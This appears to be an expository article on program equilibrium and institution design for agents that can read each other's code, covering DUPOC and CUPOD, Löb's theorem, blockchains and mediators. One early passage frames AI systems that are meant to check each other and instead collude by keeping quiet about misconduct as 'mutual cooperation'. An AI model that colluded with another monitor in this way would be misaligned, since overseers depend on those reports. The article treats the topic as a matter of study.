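# Institution design for agents whose source code is open to a shared mechanism

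## Programs, published rules and the outcomes they produce

Institution design is the study of how to write rules that produce an intended result even when each participant follows their own interest. Auctions, courts, stock exchanges and unwritten customs are all institutions in this sense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes institutions as social structure that promotes cooperation, ranging from decentralised, informal norms to centralised, formal legal systems.

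In one branch of the subject, the participants are computer programs that act on behalf of the people who write and submit them. An open-source agent is a program of this kind whose source code other programs can read before they act. The designer writes the rules, and the shared mechanism is the set of published rules, or the central program, that turns everyone's submissions into an outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also uses open-source agents as formal models of human organisations, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code.

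### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two programmers, A and B, use the same computer, and each must decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it. Each does best of all by keeping their own space closed while using the other's. The example comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, the paper that gave this field its central definition, and it is an instance of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Opening the space counts as cooperating and keeping it closed counts as defecting. With the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

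| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to defection.

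The term "cooperate" reflects the players' point of view, and an outsider may hope that they fail to do it. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems whose job is to check one another. If each system is individually tempted to report the other's misconduct, then reporting is defection, and mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet. This is collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that defeats the purpose of the institution they act in.

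### Submitting a program instead of an action

Players who choose at the same moment cannot act on "I will cooperate if you will", because neither can see what the other is doing. People get around this by making commitments that depend on other commitments. The economics paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each party's promise to honour the contract is conditional on the other's promise.

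Programs can do the same thing without a court. Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation, in the early days of computing, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In the program version of the disk game, A and B each submit a program instead of picking an action. Each program receives the other's text and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The table then determines the payoffs as before.

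A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs to submit, so no player gains by switching programs while the others keep theirs. The definition requires every program to finish and return an action, but two programs that each wait for the other's answer could run forever. Tennenholtz rules this out by allowing only programs without loops.

Now let both programmers submit this:

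> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. If A submits any other program, the texts differ and B's program defects. A then gets 0 if the new program defects or −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. In the original game, A could get 3 by defecting because B's action was fixed. Here B's action depends on the program A submits, so A can't get 3. The pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields mutual cooperation in a game played once, without reputation or court enforcement.

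The exact-copy program is older than the definition of program equilibrium. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace the program to McAfee in 1984 and to Howard in 1988, who wrote his version in BASIC. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept as well. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The exact-copy program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

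### What a changed comment does

Programmers leave comments in their code, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips. Suppose B submits the exact-copy program with one comment added. The comment changes the program's text but not its instructions. A's and B's programs each compare the two files, find a mismatch and defect. Both players get 0, although both programmers wanted to cooperate and wrote essentially the same code. Critch (2016) uses this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* to call the equilibrium "highly fragile".

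The original pair is still an equilibrium despite the comment. The mismatched pair is not, since A could resubmit using B's text and get 2. But if A and B both do this at the same time, they swap texts and still don't match. To avoid this, they must agree in advance on every character of the file. LaVictoire and colleagues criticize the exact-copy program for requiring such prior coordination beyond the exchange of source code, and say that a population of such programs would amount to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but any two programmers whose programs cooperate would still have had to anticipate each other.

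Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe two ways for a program to respond to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. The program can run the opponent and observe the result, or it can try to prove a fact about the opponent's behaviour. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") use proofs. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

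### Readable code allows good outcomes and does not select them

Letting programs read each other doesn't fully solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it adds new stable outcomes without removing mutual defection. Two programs that ignore their input and always defect are still a program equilibrium, since, as in the original game, nothing earns more than 0 against a player that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every pure Nash equilibrium of the underlying game (one in which nobody randomises) is also a program equilibrium.

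The new equilibria also include both good and bad outcomes. Tennenholtz's main theorem is that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, provided that each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. In the disk game that minimum is 0, because a player who faces certain defection can always defect too.

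In one lopsided deal, A always cooperates and B tosses a fair coin between cooperating and defecting. A averages 0.5 (half the time 2, half the time −1), and B averages 2.5 (half the time 2, half the time 3). The deal is stable if both programmers submit the same text: "if the other program matches this one, play your part of the deal; otherwise defect". A does worse than if both always cooperated, but if either programmer alone submits anything else, the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 0, which is less than either average. A similar construction works for more than two players. Each program checks all the other texts, and if one of them differs, everybody else plays whatever hurts that player most.

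The definition of program equilibrium allows outcomes that are fair, lopsided or useless to everyone involved, so I think stability alone is a weak reason for a designer to choose one.

### Who reads whom

The disk game is a special case of a more general setup in which a designer publishes a mechanism M and each party i, having seen M, submits a program pᵢ. The mechanism produces an outcome, M(p₁, …, pₙ), and each party has its own preferences over outcomes. The submissions are in equilibrium if no party can get an outcome it prefers by replacing its own pᵢ while the others stay the same. In an auction, M is the rule that determines the winner and the price, and the pᵢ are bidding programs. Tennenholtz mentions eBay's automatic bidders as a simple and familiar case.

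The designer must fix M without knowing what people will submit, and those people can then study M for as long as they like.

Discussions of "transparent" or "open-source" institutions often treat three arrangements as one, though they behave quite differently. In the disk game, the agents' programs read each other. The shared computer only runs the two programs, which contain all the conditional rules. Tennenholtz makes the same distinction, writing that one may view the computer as a mediator, but that the interaction happens because one player's program reasons about another's.

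Alternatively, the central program can read the agents. For example, a program M could compare the two submitted files, then cooperate for both parties if the files are identical and defect for both if they are not. With the exact-copy text, the result is the same as before. But the submissions no longer need to be able to read anything, so they could be two passwords. The parties have to trust M's reading instead of their own. Mediators build on this arrangement. They are central programs that play for whoever delegates to them and can base their actions on who has delegated.

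Alternatively, the agents can read the central program M, which receives only the bids or messages they send it. Traders on an electronic exchange with a published rulebook are ordinarily in this position. Reading the rules does not alone help agents cooperate. If two programs have the full rules of the disk game but cannot read each other, defecting remains as advantageous as it was at the start. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if neither program learns anything about the other, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are just the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. Reading M does, however, let an agent look for inputs that the designer never considered.

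A result about one arrangement may not hold for another. An exchange can publish its matching rules without disclosing any trader's algorithm, and a regulator can obtain all the algorithms without letting the traders read each other's. Duclaux and colleagues go further and treat how much each agent can see of the others as something the designer chooses.

### Blockchains

Most of the theory above concerns submissions to a hypothetical computer. Blockchains are a working example, with real money at stake. Stock exchanges also apply published rulebooks to automated traders and handle far larger sums, but a blockchain's rules are themselves public code, which other programs can read before they act.

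A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, and many computers keep identical copies of it. To change the ledger, a user sends a transaction, a signed request such as "move five coins from my account to this one". A block is an ordered batch of transactions, attached to the block before it. Validators are the computer operators who propose the next block or confirm one that someone else has proposed. On the Ethereum blockchain, validators put up a deposit that they can lose if they break the rules, and a random draw decides who proposes next.

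A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when somebody calls it. It need not be a contract in law. For example, a smart contract might hold reserves of two currencies and swap one for the other at a price that a formula computes from the reserves. Anyone can inspect the compiled code, and developers often publish the human-readable source too. Unless the author built in a way to change the code, it stays the same even if it contains mistakes.

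Many blockchains, including Ethereum, hold new transactions in a public queue, often called the mempool, until a validator includes them in a block. Anyone watching the queue can see what other people are about to do. Because each swap moves the price for the next one, whoever can include, exclude or reorder transactions within a block can profit from doing so. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

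Blockchains fit the general model rather well. M is the code of the smart contracts together with the rules by which validators order and execute transactions. The pᵢ are the trading programs, and other contracts, that interact with it. Anyone can join without permission, so a designer can't count on knowing the participants or on their good behavior. Cooper and colleagues list smart contracts among the things that program games could model. Blockchains even link code to action more closely than the theory requires. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the players' programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they select. For assets recorded on a blockchain's ledger, running the code also carries out the result, so when a contract's instruction to pay executes, the money has moved.

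Agents can read all of M but only part of one another, because a trading program usually runs on its owner's private machine and other agents see only the transactions it sends and any contracts it has placed on the blockchain. In the disk game, by contrast, each side sees the other's complete text, so theorems about full mutual reading don't apply to these trading programs without further argument.

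### Two ways for readable rules to go wrong

One of the two main ways institutions of this kind surprise their designers is that a well-meant rule produces the bad outcome without anyone attacking it. The changed comment is a mild example. CUPOD is a stranger one. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, yet Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of it defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs. They also prove that two such copies of DUPOC cooperate, even though DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

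The other is that somebody reads the rule and finds a profitable use for it that its author did not intend. In blockchain protocols, such a use is called an exploit when the code permits it and other users lose money. The same thing can happen without computers. Shops sometimes promise to match any competitor's lower price, which appears to benefit customers. Once every seller has made the promise, a seller who cuts prices wins no customers, because rivals' prices fall automatically. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work from 1986 showing that such clauses can make charging the monopoly price the best strategy for every seller, whatever the others do. Customers then pay more, even though every shop keeps its public promise.

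## Why lenient rules can defect and guarded rules can cooperate

CUPOD and DUPOC, the two proof-based programs above, are each a few lines long. They check only proofs of at most k characters.

```
CUPOD(k), given an opponent:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if the search finds one, defect
    otherwise, cooperate

DUPOC(k), given an opponent:
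    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if the search finds one, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

A proof here is a formal derivation in a system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a system about numbers can also prove facts about programs written in any language.

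The limit k on proof length can change what CUPOD does. Against a one-line program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets −1, because ten characters are too few to prove that the opponent defects. With k at a billion, CUPOD has room for about 200,000 pages, finds the easy proof and defects.

### The guess that most people get wrong

When k is large, as already mentioned, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect. Most people expect the opposite.

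The usual reasoning predicts that two copies of DUPOC will defect against each other. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. On this account, such a proof would have to show that the second copy finds a proof that the first copy finds a proof, and so on forever. No finite text can hold all that, so both searches fail. The same reasoning predicts that two CUPODs will cooperate, because neither finds a proof that the other will defect.

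In informal polls at several talks, Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the DUPOC question. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* reports an earlier informal poll, in which Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. Every one of them either guessed wrong at first or argued invalidly for cooperation (for instance, "it would be better to cooperate, so they will").

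Both predictions are false once k is large enough. In the disk game, the guarded programs then get 2 each and the lenient ones get 0.

### A statement that makes itself true

The proof rests on a 1955 theorem in logic by Martin Löb. Write Prov(n, p) for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let Coop(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Anyone who reads DUPOC's code can verify this implication:

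> Prov(k, Coop(k)) → Coop(k)

If a short enough proof exists, the search finds it and the program cooperates. Critch and colleagues call a statement self-fulfilling if the proof system can verify that a short enough proof of the statement would make it true.

The implication only applies if a proof exists. Löb's theorem guarantees that one does, because whenever a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. For most statements, the system can't prove that implication. If it could do so for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

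Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to a program that stops looking for a proof after k characters. The original theorem doesn't apply directly because it puts no limit on the length of proofs. The bounded version covers any statement p(k) about a number k, and any computable limit f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves Prov(f(k), p(k)) → p(k) for all k above some threshold, then it proves p(k) itself for all k above a possibly higher threshold. This simple form assumes that writing out a check of a proof takes length proportional to the proof.

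For DUPOC, f(k) is just k. The argument also needs a smaller limit, somewhere between log k and k, and √k will do.

1. **Write a sentence about itself.** Call it Ψ(k). It amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then Coop(k)". In symbols, the system proves Ψ(k) ↔ [Prov(√k, Ψ(k)) → Coop(k)]. The self-reference is legitimate, and uses much the same trick as a program that prints its own source code. Number all sentence templates, and write a template about "the sentence that results from filling template n with the number n". Putting that template's own number in for n gives a sentence about itself.

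2. **Suppose that Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters.** Unpacking Ψ(k) then gives a proof of "if Prov(√k, Ψ(k)), then Coop(k)". Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also write out the check, which gives a proof of Prov(√k, Ψ(k)). The check takes at most c√k characters for some constant c. Joining the two gives a proof of Coop(k), with a length of roughly (1 + c)√k plus a few multiples of log k. For large k, this is less than k.

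3. **Use DUPOC's code.** Each copy finds any proof of Coop(k) that has at most k characters, and then cooperates. So, on the supposition in step 2, Coop(k) is true.

4. **Notice what steps 2 and 3 have proved.** They show that if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then Coop(k). But that is exactly Ψ(k). So the system has now proved Ψ(k) outright, without supposing anything.

5. **Measure that proof.** It covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k costs roughly the space needed to write k down, which is 13 digits when k is a trillion. For large k, the total is less than √k. The supposition in step 2 is therefore true, and Coop(k) follows, with a proof short enough for both copies to find.

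The proof above uses only the fact that each program cooperates if there is a short proof of cooperation. It doesn't replay either program's search, so it avoids the infinite regress that would arise if a proof had to replay the other program's search, including that search's replay of the first one.

For CUPOD, the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)" takes the place of Coop(k). It is also self-fulfilling, since a copy that finds a proof of it defects. The same five steps produce a short proof of defection, and both copies find it. CUPOD cooperates by default only when its search fails, so the default never applies here. The same argument doesn't show that two DUPOCs defect, because finding a proof of defection triggers nothing in DUPOC's code, and so the statement that they defect isn't self-fulfilling.

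When k is small, the audiences' predictions are right because both searches fail, so two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect. Raising k past some threshold reverses both results. A designer could therefore test a lenient rule on weak agents, see them cooperate, and later find that stronger agents defect under the same rule. The theorems show only that the threshold exists, so its value is unknown. Critch and colleagues list tracking the required proof lengths as an open problem.

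### What DUPOC rewards

DUPOC cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. This holds at every k, including values too small for DUPOC to cooperate with anyone. By the same reasoning, CUPOD never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that also defect.

Unlike the exact-copy program, DUPOC can cooperate with an opponent that isn't a copy of it, so an added comment or a different programming language need not prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves this for a broad class of programs. A program belongs to the class if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if it searches somewhat further when the opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate with each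 other once both search limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It defects even against an opponent that is certain to cooperate if the opponent's code is so tangled that no proof of this fits within k characters. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can analyze, but it also penalizes cooperative agents whose code is hard to read.

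Two cooperating DUPOCs are a program equilibrium for the same reason that two exact-copy programs are. Neither player can get 3 by switching to a program that defects, because the opponent reads the new program too. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* adds that this holds even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can affect the other.

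### The lenient program loses to the guarded one

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC plays CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. An argument from symmetry may not work, because although CUPOD is DUPOC with the letters C and D swapped, the proof checker inside the two programs stays the same. A proof about C might therefore have no counterpart of the same length about D.

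Duclaux and colleagues get around this by building a proof system in which every proof has such a twin. The system has two symbols for the two actions, and one axiom (included in both orders) under which one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

DUPOC looks for a proof that "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD looks for a proof that "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". Swapping cooperation with defection, and DUPOC with CUPOD, turns the first statement into the second, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets −1.

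This result holds for every k, but only for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built. The symmetry argument would fail in a system that treats the two actions differently.

CUPOD does badly in both matches, then. It defects against its own copy, where trust would have paid, and it trusts DUPOC, which defects.

### Conditional versions, and a mistake

DUPOC asks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, full stop. Critch and colleagues also define two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements:

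- CIMCIC(k) ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Otherwise it defects.
- DIMCID(k) ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Otherwise it cooperates.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for large k, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC. A short proof that both sides cooperate could be extended by a few lines to prove the conditional each CIMCIC is looking for, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates." Mutual cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling, and the bounded theorem applies. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving this conditional, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent must too.

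Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID, which sounds like a reasonable precaution against being exploited, defects against every program when k is large enough. This corrects the 2022 paper, which states that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

DIMCID defects because of what "if" means in formal logic, where "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" therefore means the same as "either I defect or my opponent defects". A short proof that DIMCID defects would need only another line or two to prove the either-or statement, and DIMCID would find that proof and defect. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does defect, whoever the opponent is. The English condition is about what would happen if DIMCID cooperated, which the formula doesn't express.

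CIMCIC avoids this problem because a short proof that it defects would also establish the conditional it searches for, which would make it cooperate and contradict the proof. To get a defecting counterpart with the same protection, one has to swap C and D throughout CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues call the result DIMDID ("defect if my defection implies defection"), and it does cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

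The table collects the outcomes for large k, with the action of the program on the left first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | undecided |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | undecided | C, C |
| **DIMCID** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

It is a little alarming that a program of a few lines did the opposite of what its designers expected, when they were specialists writing about how counterintuitive such programs are. Duclaux and colleagues call such arguments laborious and error-prone by hand, and they wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program (the kernel) checks every step of a proof. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most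 of it, which doesn't weaken the proofs, because the kernel checks them regardless of who wrote them. About 96,000 of the lines prove one part of step 2 above, that the system can write out the check of a proof without it becoming too long, which the 2022 paper had assumed.

The kernel can't check whether the definitions capture what people mean. Readers still have to trust ten definitions and an existing library of formal logic. DIMCID's problem, for example, lay in a condition that meant something other than its English name suggests.

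### Pairs that stay undecided

Duclaux and colleagues analyze 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. They settle 69 of these pairs. The other nine, including CUPOD against CIMCIC, are difficult because one program's choice depends on proving that another program's search fails.

Suppose a program cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CUPOD's, and cooperates if the search fails. The search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the program's search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing.

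When a search for a proof of at most k characters fails, a proof of that failure always exists, because one can check and reject every candidate. But it may be far too long. Duclaux and colleagues show with an example that a proof of failure can't always fit within the search's own limit. Their program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No such proof can exist, since finding one would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. The search therefore fails and the program defects, so "This program defects" is true but has no proof within k characters.

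For the nine pairs, how much longer than the search a proof of failure must be depends on an open question in logic. The question is how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Known results give a lower bound of n to some small positive power, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. They would be enough if any of the disputed searches in the nine pairs succeeded. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that these searches fail, and they label this a convention.

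The same difficulty affects one of the more attractive programs in the field. DUPOC cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which programs that always defect can exploit. LaVictoire and colleagues described PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators. Their version could search through proofs of any length, and Critch and colleagues later asked whether a version with a limit on proof length exists.

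Duclaux and colleagues wrote a limited version of PrudentBot, but whether two copies of it cooperate is undecided. To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy's proof search would fail against a defector. The unlimited version makes this check in a stronger proof system, while the limited one can only search further. If the disputed proofs don't fit within k characters, two copies of the limited version defect against each other.

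### An affidavit for institutions

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the DUPOC result, and they draft a document for the purpose, which they call a cooperative affidavit. Two institutions, A and B, have each adopted policies and a culture under which they cooperate once they know that the other will. Representatives of each have inspected the other's policies, culture and personnel, and have attached their findings. The document then argues as follows:

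1. This signed document, with its attached records, is a self-evident and self-fulfilling prediction that A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand it, so each side can tell that the other is going to cooperate.
3. When A concludes that B will cooperate, A's policies and culture lead it to cooperate. The same is true of B with regard to A.
4. Therefore, A and B will cooperate.

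The argument is openly circular, since its first premise asserts the conclusion. The document only triggers policies that both sides already have. Its signatures, unlike those on a contract, create no obligations for a court to enforce.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which corresponds to the implication in DUPOC's code, "if there is a proof that we cooperate, we cooperate". The inspection records are included so that outsiders can verify this premise. Premises 1 and 2 serve as the proof. The affidavit goes slightly beyond what has been proved, because the established proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, Ψ, whereas the affidavit is an argument that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the theorem can be proved in this more direct way, and they list this as the first of their ten open problems.

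Premise 3 is also the premise on which institutions differ most from programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs in this model can be fully transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. The code that DUPOC reads is the code that runs. An inspection report, however, describes an institution as it was on the day of the visit, and by the time the institution has to cooperate, the director may have left or the board may have found an exception. Two institutions with a long record of keeping to their published policies could probably use such a document. For two that distrust each other, the hard part is establishing premise 3, and the affidavit doesn't help with that.

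The CUPOD result gives a more practical warning about transparency. Some institutions get along mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection, and would defect if they did. Critch and colleagues note that becoming transparent could then cause the defection both sides feared. They advise adopting DUPOC-like policies before becoming transparent.

Critch and colleagues support the comparison with research on self-fulfilling prophecies, from teachers' expectations of pupils to runs on currencies. They also cite a dissent by the economist Paul Krugman, who argued that the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for self-fulfilling crises than some researchers had claimed, because such crises are hard to distinguish from those that would have happened anyway. This research makes it plausible that expectations can bring about what people expect. It is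 much weaker evidence that a signed circular argument would do the same, and they give no example of institutions that have tried one.

### Search costs, and agents that don't use proofs

One objection is that the search is hopelessly slow, because the programs as written go through every possible text in order. Critch and colleagues' code uses 100 printable characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ texts of length 20, and a useful proof would be far longer.

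Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An affidavit similarly lets institutions check an argument instead of finding one.

The reply is correct, but it brings back some of the prior coordination that DUPOC was meant to avoid, because the right proof depends on the details of both programs. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and freedom in how people write their agents. They expect practical versions to use the search heuristics of existing proof software, and they conjecture that two DUPOCs could cooperate this way on an ordinary retail computer. Duclaux and colleagues don't test this conjecture. They consider running the searches impractical and instead prove what the programs would do.

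Search order also doesn't help when there is no proof to find. DUPOC defects if it runs out of time, so nobody can exploit it. But CUPOD cooperates in that case, so an opponent could exploit it by having code that is slow to analyze.

The other common objection is that real agents, whether people or neural networks, don't decide by searching for formal proofs. Part of Critch and colleagues' answer is a version of DUPOC that tolerates uncertainty. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. This answers only part of the objection, because the result allows for some randomness in behavior but still requires the agents to prove things about each other.

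Critch and colleagues answer more generally by listing what the theorem needs. An agent must be able to represent numbers and computable functions (and to use abbreviations), derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations, including the resources they require. They argue that any sufficiently general reasoner could gain from these abilities, so there is "some reason to expect" similar results for advanced AI systems. This modest claim seems about right. A neural network might well follow the argument for cooperation, but for the theorem to apply, following it would have to reliably make the network cooperate, and its opponent would have to be able to verify this in advance. Duclaux and colleagues leave the gap between their toy programs and large language models to future work, and suggest that research into the internal computations of such models might help close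 it.

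## Central programs that act for the agents

Two agents can cooperate without reading each other's code if both delegate to the same mediator, a central program that chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it.

The standard reference for the idea is *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009). Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes this kind of mediator as a reliable party that follows an announced protocol but can't force agents to use it, so any agent may still play directly. Its everyday examples are brokers and the routers in computer networks.

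Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, define the mediator as a conditional contract. Each player has their ordinary actions plus one more, m, which means "play for me". If z is the full list of choices and T is the set of players who chose m, the contract specifies, for every possible z, the actions c(z) that the mediator will take for the members of T. Player i's payoff is then uᵢ(c(z), z₋T), where uᵢ is the payoff function of the original game and z₋T stands for the actions of those who play for themselves. This mediator therefore never pays or fines players, or forbids any action. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz chose these limits deliberately, because a mediator that could watch everyone and levy unlimited fines could enforce any outcome, but few real administrators have that power.

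A mediated equilibrium is an outcome that some mediator can sustain with everyone delegating, because no player gains by withdrawing.

### The disk game with a mediator

Suppose a mediator for the disk game publishes this rule:

> If both players delegate, cooperate for both. If only one delegates, defect for that player.

Each player now has three choices. With the same payoffs as before (A's first), the game becomes:

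| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A delegates** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates directly, the mediator defects for A, so A gets 3 by delegating, the same as by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by either delegating or defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So delegating is never worse for A than acting alone, and it is better when B delegates too, which means A doesn't have to predict B's choice or look at B's code.

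Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, since delegating against a defector also earns 0. But neither player has a reason to defect rather than delegate, because a player who delegates earns no less even if the other never does.

Monderer and Tennenholtz sought a stronger kind of stability, called strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their choices together in a way that benefits every member. Joint delegation to the mediator is a strong equilibrium, but mutual defection is not, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. A strong equilibrium of a game with a mediator is called a strong mediated equilibrium.

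Such equilibria exist in many games where the players are interchangeable. If there are n players and k! (1 × 2 × … × k) divides n, some mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff and withstand deviations by any group of up to k players. Tennenholtz gives the example of Israel's parliament, which has 120 members. Because 120 is 5!, the result covers groups of up to five members in any anonymous game they play. If k! doesn't divide n, a suitable mediator may not exist.

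### Recommending, reading and acting

A correlating device is a weaker kind of go-between. It draws a combination of actions from a published probability distribution and privately tells each player their own action. If nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

In the disk game, a correlating device achieves nothing, because a player advised to cooperate earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The mediator works because a player who has delegated to it no longer chooses a move.

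Recommendations help when players mainly want to match each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two parties choosing a message format for their negotiating agents. If both choose free-form language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose different formats, each gets −2. In one equilibrium they randomize independently, and each averages about 0.92 because they often fail to match. A device that tosses one coin and recommends the same format to both gives each an average of 4, and neither gains by ignoring it.

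A mediator also differs from a program that reads its rival's code, because the conditional rule is in the mediator and not in the agents. A neural network that nobody can analyze can therefore delegate as easily as a five-line program, as long as its owner trusts the mediator to follow the published rule.

### A lopsided mediator is just as stable

In a variant, when both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for player 1 and defects for player 2 with probability q, and cooperates for both with probability 1 − q. It still defects for a lone delegator.

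Player 1 averages 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, and player 2 averages 2(1 − q) + 3q = 2 + q. If player 1 withdraws, the mediator defects for player 2, and player 1 gets at most 0. So player 1 has no reason to withdraw when 2 − 3q ≥ 0, or q ≤ 2/3.

| q | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

At q = 1/2, the players get 0.5 and 2.5, the same as in the unequal deal that two matching programs could sustain. At q = 2/3, player 1 gets nothing, the same as without a mediator, and player 2 gets the whole gain.

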